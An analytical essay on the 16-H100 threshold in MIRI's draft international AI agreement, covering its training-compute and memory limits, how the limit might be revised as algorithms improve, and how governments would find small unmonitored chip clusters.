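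Nvidia also sells desktop GPUs for AI work that often come within a factor of three of its data-center chips, and the contributor expected the treaty to classify them as AI chips and control them. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* likewise treats some gaming GPUs as potential substitutes for data-center chips. People who thought the limit applied to any eight gaming cards had misread the book, but they were right that the rules might reach consumer hardware. The treaty's drafters mostly left the definition of an AI chip to a future technical body, and the contributor held only weak opinions about where that body should draw the line.

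## The 16-H100 threshold in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Much of its wording on chips comes directly from the draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. In a footnote to the treaty's Article II, which contains the definitions, the drafters are less sure of 16 than of the book's limit of eight, and write only that it is "likely still safe for some time yet".

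In the 2026 text of the agreement, Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s instead of the earlier 990 trillion. This lowers the chip's total processing performance (TPP) from 15,840 to 15,824 and the limit for 16 of them from 253,440 to 253,184, a difference of 0.1%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced a more important change, an added limit on memory meant to make it harder to train a model secretly on many small, scattered groups of chips.

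The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, 16 times the H100's 80. It is strictest for chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so nine H200s fit under the limit but ten exceed it. An owner could easily miss the memory limit, because the appendix on finding chips in the same 2026 text still defines a covered cluster by speed alone, and MIRI's May 2026 summary gives only the figure of 16 H100-equivalents. A shorter version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference also gives that figure but leaves out the agreement's articles.

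### What counts as a covered cluster

A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster, with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or, since the revision, more memory. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they meet any of three tests:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to work on the same jobs.

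The draft agreement measures capacity by adding up the rated TPP of each chip, with no deduction for slow connections or unplugged chips.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so ordinary people would not link their computers into a cluster by accident. That speed is very slow for a data center, where chips inside one H100 server can exchange data nearly 300 times as fast. The speed test matters only for machines in different places, and it applies to them even if the owner never uses the link for joint work.

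The draft gives five examples of covered clusters. One is a set of three servers in the same building with eight H100s each, or 24 chips. Another is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in one rack, so a buyer could exceed the threshold with one purchase. The others are Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips, and every supercomputer. The TPUv6e is slightly slower than an H100, so 32 of them equal about 30 H100s.

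Two full H100 servers contain exactly 16 chips, and the draft is inconsistent about that number. It defines a covered cluster as more than 16 but describes the holdings that may stay unmonitored as less than 16. The definition presumably takes precedence, which would leave both servers outside the rule.

### The limits on training

The number 16 depends on the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP because this is a little below the compute developers had used to train models that were near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The drafters note that arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

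Existing AI laws set much higher thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers of large models without banning the models, so the draft agreement is stricter by more than the difference in thresholds.

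MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the MIRI team argues that not knowing how much compute is dangerous is a reason to set a low limit.

The agreement would lose part of its safety margin before it took effect. The team imagines it starting one to two years after publication, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a 2025 run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP (the size of DeepSeek-V3's) after one year, and a 2025 run of 9×10²⁴ FLOP after two. The ban might therefore permit new models as good as the near-frontier models of 2025, or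 somewhat better.

Scher and colleagues set the approval threshold at 10²² FLOP because models of that size had so far appeared harmless and because a hobbyist would not reach it by accident.

The agreement sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training because of models already in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot realistically stop people from running these models, but the drafters think governments can stop people from changing them much.

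### How the drafters arrive at 16

The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so the drafters use the H100's 8-bit speed, about 1,980 trillion operations per second. They assume 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1.98×10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that rate 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. They need a hundred times as long, two years, to reach 10²⁴. The same calculation for other numbers of chips, at $30,000 each, gives:

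| H100s | Cost in mid-2025 | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (ceiling for further training) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $240,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 | $480,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 32 | $960,000 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 64 | $1.9 million | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |

Scher and colleagues conclude that people could reach the lower training threshold with undeclared chips but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the threshold at which training is banned. MIRI adds that a two-year training run would be longer than any previous one and that somebody might notice it.

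MIRI doesn't apply the calculation to the 10²³ FLOP ceiling on further training, where the result is much less reassuring. An owner of 16 H100s could train a downloaded model past that ceiling in ten weeks, without any inspector watching. Cutting the limit to eight chips would only extend this to five months. The slow speed of so few chips therefore does little to enforce the ceiling on private owners, and governments would have to rely on penalties and on people reporting what they know.

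Newer chips also shorten the times. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's TPP, but it does raise the count of training operations. Sixteen H100-equivalents of chips that can train in 4-bit format would reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations in about one year instead of two. The run would not necessarily produce a better model, because shorter numbers carry less information.

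Nothing in the table singles out 16 as the threshold. The drafters' other reasons concern the people affected and the difficulty of the search. Very few individuals own chips worth half a million dollars, and nobody would exceed the threshold by keeping a few old game consoles. That is an argument against a much lower threshold, but not against 32, which would affect even fewer people.

The difficulty of finding small clusters is also a reason to set a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues say they picked 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce, but MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The team decided not to give this problem much weight. By contrast, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because countries could not reliably detect them. Scher and colleagues use this example to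 support finding clusters in stages, starting with the largest.

Authorities would aim to have every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring by the tenth day, every cluster above 100 by the hundredth day, and the rest within two years. These deadlines are based on how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 12 days for 1,000 H100s, 117 days for 100, and two years for 16.

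Article V, which deals with chip holdings, is stricter than this timetable and gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters. They could meet that deadline for the smallest clusters only if nearly all their owners came forward.

### The case for 64

One reader of the November announcement thought 16 was too low. The largest known training runs had used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so the reader saw no need to stop private owners well short of that scale. Sixteen H100s at half their 16-bit speed would take about 1,980 years to get there. The reader assumed that methods might become ten times as efficient, asked for a delay of about 50 years, and arrived at 64 chips:

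(5×10²⁶ ÷ 10) ÷ (64 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6×10⁹ seconds ≈ 50 years

Another reader added that 16 H100s don't have enough memory for a frontier training run in any case.

The authors replied that the two sides were aiming at different ceilings. The agreement's ban is at 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times below the reader's figure, which explains most of the disagreement. They also recommended using the 8-bit speed, which cuts the reader's 50 years to 25. Under the agreement's ban, an owner of 64 H100s could finish a forbidden run in six months. By Epoch AI's reasoning, a training run stops making economic sense only after nine months. With up to about 42 H100s, the run would take longer than that.

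The dispute is therefore about whether the ban should be at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI shares the reader's starting point, having written in November 2025 that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The weak point in the reader's calculation is the allowance for better methods. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, and the 50-year delay soon disappears. The delay would last only if the agreement's ban on AI research worked almost perfectly.

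But the same reasoning weakens the case for 16. If the research ban fails and methods improve threefold per year, they make up the fourfold difference between 16 and 64 chips in about 15 months, so the lower limit adds only that much delay. If the ban holds, either limit keeps private owners far from the largest runs of 2025. The choice between them matters most if research slows greatly but doesn't stop.

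Another reader worried that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under two hours. The reader thought that a chip limit low enough to prevent this would be impractical to enforce, and that a plan should not depend on one.

### Duties above the line

The owner of a covered cluster would first have to declare it, including how the chips are connected to one another.

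Many owners would then have to move their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay in place if inspectors could secure it. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to go into a limited number of shared facilities, so a university with 40 or even 400 H100s could not keep them on campus unless the campus housed such a facility. As a possible standard, Article V suggests that inspectors be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

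Governments would also try to keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computers to make it easier to check what the chips are doing. The 1991 START I treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues admit that this might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

The owner would keep legal title to the chips and could use them remotely, but the agreement's technical body could restrict the speed of the chips or of the connections between them. The owner might also have to accept a device that lets the US and Chinese governments jointly switch the chips off. If the owner's country left the agreement, that country would have to hand over its covered clusters to approved control abroad or make them permanently useless. American owners might claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

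A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so someone with 16 working H100s and one broken one would have a covered cluster. The owner would also need permission to strip the broken chip for parts.

Any planned transfer of AI chips requires approval and 14 days' notice, even outside covered clusters, and the provisional definition of AI chips includes GPUs in general. Read literally, the rule would require someone to notify an international body two weeks before selling a used gaming card. This is almost certainly not the intention, since Scher and colleagues ask in their commentary only for "reasonable effort" to watch sales above one H100-equivalent. But the article itself has no exception for smaller sales, and a government would need one there.

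### Freedoms below the line

An owner with 16 H100s or fewer could keep them at home or in an office without declaring them. The owner could run any existing model, including the large ones available for download, and could train new models with up to 10²² FLOP without seeking approval.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval however few chips the owner has. An owner would reach that limit after a week with 16 H100s, or after about four months with one. The owner's government would have to report the run before it started and supply all the code and training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the training site, and each would have to agree in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The two governments seem unlikely to send inspectors to a private home, so a private owner would probably stop at 10²² FLOP or use a declared facility.

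Nobody may combine or network small holdings so that they exceed the limit, use them for forbidden training, or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Without the rule against rotation, inspectors could find a lawful number of chips at every site they visited.

The rule against splitting up clusters could prevent people who already own slightly more than 16 H100s from selling the excess. Suppose someone has 20 when the agreement takes effect and wants to sell four. The article forbids reassigning chips so that a cluster is no longer covered, and a strict official could apply this to the sale. Yet someone who started buying a month later could stop at 16 and have no obligations. Allowing approved transfers might solve the first owner's problem, but the draft doesn't provide for them.

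### Sets of chips and the people who own them

In their announcement of the agreement, Scher and colleagues describe the limit as one on the number of chips "in any one unmonitored facility". The definition in the agreement applies to a set of chips. Neither wording limits how many chips a person may have. This suits the limit's purpose, because a training run needs chips that can work together, whoever owns them. A limit per person would also be easy to avoid by registering chips in the names of relatives or shell companies. But owners can't always tell whether they are over the limit just by counting their chips.

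An engineer might keep 12 H100s at home and 12 at an office across town. If an ordinary broadband connection joins the two sites and the chips never share a job, they meet none of the three tests for a networked cluster, and the engineer can have 24 unmonitored H100s without breaking any rule. The same arrangement would violate the ban on splitting if all 24 had been at the office and the engineer had taken half of them home to escape monitoring. Running a single job across both sites would also turn them into a covered cluster.

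The definition allows a harsher reading because it covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and the chips in a set need not be connected. Taken literally, this is absurd, since any 17 H100s in the world form a set. A prosecutor might still argue that one person's chips form a set wherever they are. The drafters' notes in the agreement and on the website If Anyone Builds It support the milder reading, since they describe clusters as sets of interconnected chips.

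Conversely, if three housemates each own six H100s, the 18 chips in their house form a covered cluster, even though no one owns enough to form one alone. The draft doesn't specify which of them would have to move chips out, or whom the government should punish if nobody did.

Few individuals own H100s, but businesses could run into the same difficulty. Three start-ups might rent separate floors of an office building and each install one eight-GPU server. The draft's example of a covered cluster is three such servers in the same building, with no mention of who owns them. The first two companies would be within the law until the third installed its server.

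A large apartment building might contain enough gaming computers to reach the limit of 16 H100s, which is equivalent to 48 to 160 home computers at MIRI's estimate of three to ten per H100. The drafters want a limit that regular people don't break, so they surely don't mean to cover the building, but the agreement doesn't define "physically co-located" in a way that would exclude it. They could fix this by adding up only chips that are in the same room or under the same person's control, although the second version would bring back the problem with relatives and shell companies.

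A club of twenty hobbyists in twenty cities, each with one H100, has no covered cluster as long as everyone works alone. If they train one model jointly over the internet, the third test applies even if their connections are slow, and all twenty chips would have to go to a declared facility. A club whose members ran separate experiments at home and pooled only the results would be a borderline case, because the draft does not explain how closely chips must be coordinated before they "perform workloads together".

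## How the limit would be changed over time

MIRI's drafters call their numbers guesses and expect officials to revise them. They mention cutting the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight as one possibility. MIRI explained its reasoning on the training limits partly for regulators who might modify them. How long any limit could last depends mostly on how fast AI methods improve, because better methods get more out of the same chips.

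### Who could change the number

The draft agreement sets up a technical body and, above it, an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. The technical body would review the limit and propose changes through its head, the Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years. Either country could veto the body's decisions, and the Council acts only by consensus, so any lasting change would need the consent of both countries.

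If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could act alone and immediately change the size that defines a covered cluster. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. In practice this is a power to tighten the rules, since it is hard to see how keeping a strict limit for a few more weeks could endanger security.

Suppose someone owns 12 H100s and the Director-General cuts the limit to eight. The owner would immediately have a covered cluster, but the draft doesn't specify how quickly the chips must be moved. Its 120-day deadline runs from the start of the agreement and doesn't cover later cuts. Selling four chips to comply might count as unlawful splitting. The limit could also return to 16 a month later, perhaps after the owner had already shipped the chips to a shared facility. National law might lag behind these changes, because a legislature that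 had written 16 into a statute would have to amend it first.

An emergency cut also affects only previously unmonitored clusters. The draft allows up to two years for finding the smallest clusters, so 30 days would achieve little unless owners came forward.

The drafters say that requiring consensus would protect the rules from short-term pressure to relax them. It would make it just as hard to lower a limit that had become too high. If China wanted to reduce it from 16 to eight and the United States did not, the limit would stay at 16. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt their recommendations.

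The technical body would get its evidence mainly from supervised training runs, which use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It could test the resulting models to see whether a given amount of computation produced more ability than before. Private owners would not have to report smaller runs, so the body might never learn of an improvement that somebody found on a few chips at home.

### A limit that falls by two-thirds a year

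The drafters rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They draw the consequence for chips themselves: to keep the same control over AI abilities, the size of the clusters that need monitoring would have to fall threefold each year too. After *t* years the limit would be:

limit = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ

The table assumes, as the drafters do, that 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

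| Years of progress | FLOP that achieve what 10²⁴ did at the start | Time 16 H100s need for them | Limit that restores the two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3×10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1×10²³ | 12 weeks | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7×10²² | 4 weeks | 0.6 |

At this rate, cutting the limit to eight would make up for less than eight months of progress. By the first review conference, a single H100 would be over the limit. If a home computer has between a third and a tenth of an H100's capacity, as MIRI estimates, it would exceed the limit on its own after three and a half to just over four and a half years. The drafters write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable in any case.

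MIRI's November 2025 draft set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, and the 2026 text keeps it there. If methods have kept improving threefold a year, a limit that held the risk at its 2025 level would now be about five H100-equivalents.

A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, so officials would not have to change the limit when Nvidia released one. Falling prices would matter more. The drafters chose 16 partly because very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips, and that reason would weaken if the same computing speed cost $50,000.

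### Estimates from 2026

Progress at the big AI companies comes partly from better methods and partly from larger computers. Only the better methods help someone with 16 chips, so the limit on private ownership shouldn't fall just because the leading models are improving.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the methods alone. They looked at pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, and then trained models on different combinations of the two. Better text accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them:

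12 × 3.7 ≈ 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year

That is well below three. But the largest runs in the experiment used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about ten minutes. Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting text may matter less for large models. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger computers usable, since long training runs on many chips tend to break down. That kind of progress doesn't help a private owner with a few chips.

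Newer data from OpenAI show a sudden acceleration. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

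This doesn't mean the chip limit should fall seven times as fast. Loss can drop because a company found better methods or because it used more chips, and the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that both contributed, because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research to a series of larger runs. If so, the long-run rate may have changed little. A METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts more weight on efficiency, which appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. That explanation is worse for a chip limit, and the public figures aren't yet enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

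Pretraining loss also leaves out a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developer rewards good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), makes this point about basing limits on loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

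These gains matter for small holdings because an owner can download a model that someone else pretrained at great expense and add only the later stage of training. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training and bans more than 10²³ FLOP of it on an existing model, but 16 H100s could reach that ceiling in ten weeks. It is unclear how much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 a private owner could reproduce with so little computation, but more efficient reinforcement learning would increase the share.

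Judging by these estimates, methods seem to improve twofold to threefold in a typical year, with occasional bursts. Even the lower rate would halve the limit every year.

### How well a research ban would have to work

Barnett (2025), one of the agreement's drafters, had already warned that continued progress in algorithms might limit what governments can achieve by controlling chips. To address this, the draft would restrict research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training it outside monitored facilities, and designing better AI chips. Countries in the agreement could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

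Officials would see steady progress coming and could lower the limit on a schedule, but sudden jumps are harder to handle. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the drafters cite. A second discovery of that size would immediately cut the appropriate limit from 16 to 2.2, and the discoverer might not tell anyone. The drafters also worry about entirely different kinds of AI that need far fewer chips, and a limit on chips would not help much against those.

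A ban wouldn't have to stop all progress to be useful. The table applies the same formula with slower rates of improvement.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Limit after 3 years | Years until the limit reaches one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (drafters' figure) | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.9-fold (from Patel and Han) | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 | 7 |
| 1.1-fold | 12 | 29 |

The proposed halt is meant to last for decades if necessary. Over that time, even progress of 50 percent a year is far too fast. The ban would have to hold progress to around 10 percent a year, which is a demanding standard for a rule about what people may study.

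The chip limit would do little to support the ban, because useful research takes so few chips. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) examines a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Contestants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, and AI agents have begun to appear in the record history. Eight H100s running at full speed for an hour perform less than 6×10¹⁹ FLOP, under a hundredth of the amount that would require approval.

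A government could easily close a public contest that publishes its entrants' code, but private experiments would be much harder to notice. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to interview, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect most researchers to obey the law and want steady jobs, and they point out that a ban on publishing and funding would slow the rest. This seems right for large, expensive projects but is less convincing for someone who already owns eight chips and works alone.

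Patel and Han's results complicate the ban, because if most of the gain comes from better training text, the ban has to cover the selection and production of text. The draft lists both among the methods used to create frontier models. But search engines and spam filters also depend on sorting good text from bad, so an inspector would often struggle to tell forbidden research from ordinary business.

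### Running a model that already exists

The drafters set the chip limit at 16 by calculating how long it would take to train a model. Running a finished model needs far less computation, and the draft would let people with only a few chips run any model they could download.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A private chip owner can therefore get nearly the best AI on the market without training a model.

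Whether the model fits on the owner's chips depends mainly on memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model with 640 billion internal numbers stored at 16 bits each. At 8 bits they could hold 1.28 trillion numbers, and at 4 bits 2.56 trillion, usually with some loss of quality. The text the model is working on also takes up some memory, so the practical maximum is lower. A downloadable model too large for this would require more chips, or slower memory to hold part of it.

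Speed is less of an obstacle. A conventional model performs about two operations per internal number for each word fragment it produces. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 8.1×10¹¹ operations. Chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for memory, so suppose that 16 H100s reach only a tenth of their top 8-bit speed:

(16 × 1.98×10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ (8.1×10¹¹) ≈ 3,900 word fragments per second

That is over 300 million a day, enough to run hundreds of conversations or AI agents at once. Many newer models use only some of their internal numbers for each fragment, so they run faster but still take as much space to store.

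In August 2025, the drafters were not very worried about people running existing models, which did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. But they added that once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. That condition looks closer now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

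Inspectors could try to check what models were doing in declared facilities. Nobody would be checking an owner with 16 chips at home, so the only remedy there would be a lower limit. Llama 3.1 405B takes about 203 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on three H100s. To keep people from running a model of that size entirely on their chips, the limit would have to be two, and smaller models would still run on a single gaming card.

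A limit of 16 still has some value. An owner using AI agents for research would have to divide the chips between running the agents and testing their ideas, while OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The limit therefore restricts how much AI labor a private person can command, but not how capable each agent is. The agreement's starting date matters more for capability than the number of chips, because every model that developers release before then stays in circulation. With a gap of three months, private owners would keep something close to the best public models of the previous season.

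### What a memory limit measures

MIRI has changed the definition of a covered cluster once, adding the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit because a developer could spread training over many small sites. MIRI's Robi Rahman argues for limits on both computing speed and memory, along with chip tracking and whistleblowing, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

Sixteen H200s calculate no faster than 16 H100s, but they have more memory, so they can hold a model about three-quarters larger. The old definition treated the two sets as equal.

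The memory limit is the more useful of the two for inference, because it restricts the size of the model a private owner can run at full speed. It would also become outdated as developers find ways to store models in less memory. If a model can be stored in 4 bits per number instead of 16 without much loss, the same memory holds a model four times as large. The technical body would then have to keep both limits under review.

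The draft doesn't make clear whether the memory on gaming cards would count toward the limit. MIRI's explanation of the change refers to "high-bandwidth memory", the fast, expensive kind in data-center chips, but the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the different kind on gaming cards. On that broader reading, a person could own up to 40 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards, with 32 gigabytes each, without exceeding the memory limit. By speed alone, MIRI's rule of thumb allows between 48 and 160 home computers. Desktop computers whose processors share one large pool of memory are harder to classify, since the draft doesn't specify how much of the pool would count.

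## How small private holdings would be found

Governments would have to find the owners who exceed the limit, whether it stays at 16 H100-equivalents or falls as methods improve. Scher and colleagues set out a plan for this in Appendix D of the draft agreement. Each country's authorities would look for every covered cluster on its territory. Other countries would then check that those authorities had not missed or hidden any. Private owners would deal mostly with their own country's authorities.

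### The timetable and the tools

The search would start with the largest clusters, which can train fastest and are easiest to see. Scher and colleagues expect this to secure most of the world's AI chips quickly, because relatively few sites hold the great majority of them. Finding most of the clusters would take much longer, since most are small.

The drafters rate eleven tools by how much each would help a country's own authorities find clusters of a given size. In the table, "high" means very useful, and "some" means somewhat useful but not reliable alone. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

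| | 10,000 and up | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for finding them | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 | Never |
| Mandatory reporting | High | High | High | High | – |
| Sales records | High | High | Some | Some | – |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some | – |
| Buyback or paid storage | – | Some | High | High | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | High | Some | – | – | – |
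| Power monitoring | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Interviews and informants | High | High | High | Some | – |
| Firmware tracking | – | – | Some | Some | – |
| Sting operations | – | – | High | High | – |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Some | High | High | – |
| Whistleblowers | Some | Some | Some | Some | – |

The last column is empty because the plan doesn't include a search for single chips. One H100 would take about 32 years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, even at the optimistic speed the drafters assume.

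The year 2 deadline applies only to the authorities. Everyone with a covered cluster would have to report it on the first day, although Scher and colleagues also write that the authorities should have all the reports by day 100. An owner of 20 H100s who waited for the government to contact them could be breaking the rules for most of two years.

The deadlines match the training times only for the smallest clusters in each group. Sixteen H100s need two years for a forbidden training run, so a search that ends in year 2 would find them at about the time the run finished. But 99 H100s have the same deadline and need only 118 days, so their owner could complete six forbidden runs before then. An extra deadline at around day 230 for clusters of more than 50 chips would narrow the gap, if the authorities could meet it.

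### What a private owner would encounter

Owners would first have to report their chips, and governments might pay them to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidized electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them later. They think such programs could accomplish much of the domestic effort to find chips.

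Buying 20 H100s from each of 1,000 owners would take a manageable $600 million at mid-2025 prices. Setting the right price would be harder. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, smuggled chips in China can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a worldwide limit raised black-market prices similarly, an offer at list price would mainly attract owners who were going to comply anyway.

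The authorities would compare owners' reports with sales records. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, and server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, would hand over records for the previous few years. University purchases would be easy to trace. Scher and colleagues rate these records as less useful for finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer, probably because a dealer's files list only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips.

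In a second table listing what foreign inspectors could use, the drafters rate sales records as very useful even for clusters of 16. This is odd, because foreign inspectors might see only a sample of the records, while the domestic authorities would have all of them.

Inspectors would visit an address after another method had identified it. A large data center is unmistakable from the inside, but a few servers in the back room of a business could have many purposes, and an inspector would have to open them to count the chips. The authorities would also interview people who build and maintain data centers, including air-conditioning technicians and hardware sellers. Interviews would work less well for finding small clusters because few people help set them up.

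Scher and colleagues give power monitoring no rating below 10,000 chips, which may be too pessimistic for private homes. The drafters compare the 700 watts that one H100 draws to the consumption of an average American home. By that comparison, a house with 17 H100s would use as much electricity as 18 houses, and a power company might notice. The same load would be ordinary in a workshop or office building. Power companies would have to screen every household's consumption to use this method.

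A chip's firmware could report where the chip is. Existing AI chips don't have this tracking, so manufacturers would have to add it in an update. Scher and colleagues suggest combining it with important security fixes so that owners have a reason to install it. They expect tracking to work better against private owners than against governments, but treat it only as a supplement because updates would be voluntary. In *Chip Wall*, Shao (2026) criticizes similar tracking proposed in the US Chip Security Act.

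The firmware plan also conflicts with the promise to leave single chips alone. From day 1, owners would have to accept location tracking on any chip that received a security or performance update. As written, this includes someone who lawfully owns two H100s, so the authorities could learn the locations of many chips they never meant to register.

Officials would run sting operations, posing as buyers or sellers of AI chips, and watch the black market, including repair shops and informal resellers. Both methods catch people who are trading, so they could stop someone from building up a new cluster after the agreement starts. They are much less likely to find someone who bought 20 H100s years earlier and has no plans to buy more or sell the ones they have.

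Whistleblowers could report someone who conceals chips. Article X of the agreement protects people who report violations in good faith. The treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website has a nearly identical Article X, which lists concealed chips among the things to report. The protection covers employees, suppliers, contractors, and family members who help. Scher and colleagues would void confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports and would let people report anonymously. They considered paying whistleblowers but left this out of the draft, noting that some might see it as paying citizens to betray their country. That worry makes sense for reports of a secret state project but hardly applies to reports of a neighbor's servers.

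Four tools have the top rating for finding a cluster of 16 chips. Reporting and compensation depend on the owner cooperating, while stings and black-market monitoring depend on the owner trading chips. To find an owner who does neither, the authorities would have only tools that the drafters consider unreliable alone, although several together might be enough. For example, sales records might identify a possible owner, and an inspection could then show whether that person has the chips.

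### Loose chips

Scher and colleagues recognize that private citizens might assemble an unmonitored cluster from "loose" chips, meaning H100-class chips outside any covered cluster. Their proposal would therefore require governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when somebody forms a new cluster. They don't explain what a reasonable effort is, so one government might require every dealer to report its customers' names, while another might only ask dealers to report suspicious orders.

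The drafters left out a full register because they expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for and count on whistleblowers to reveal new clusters.

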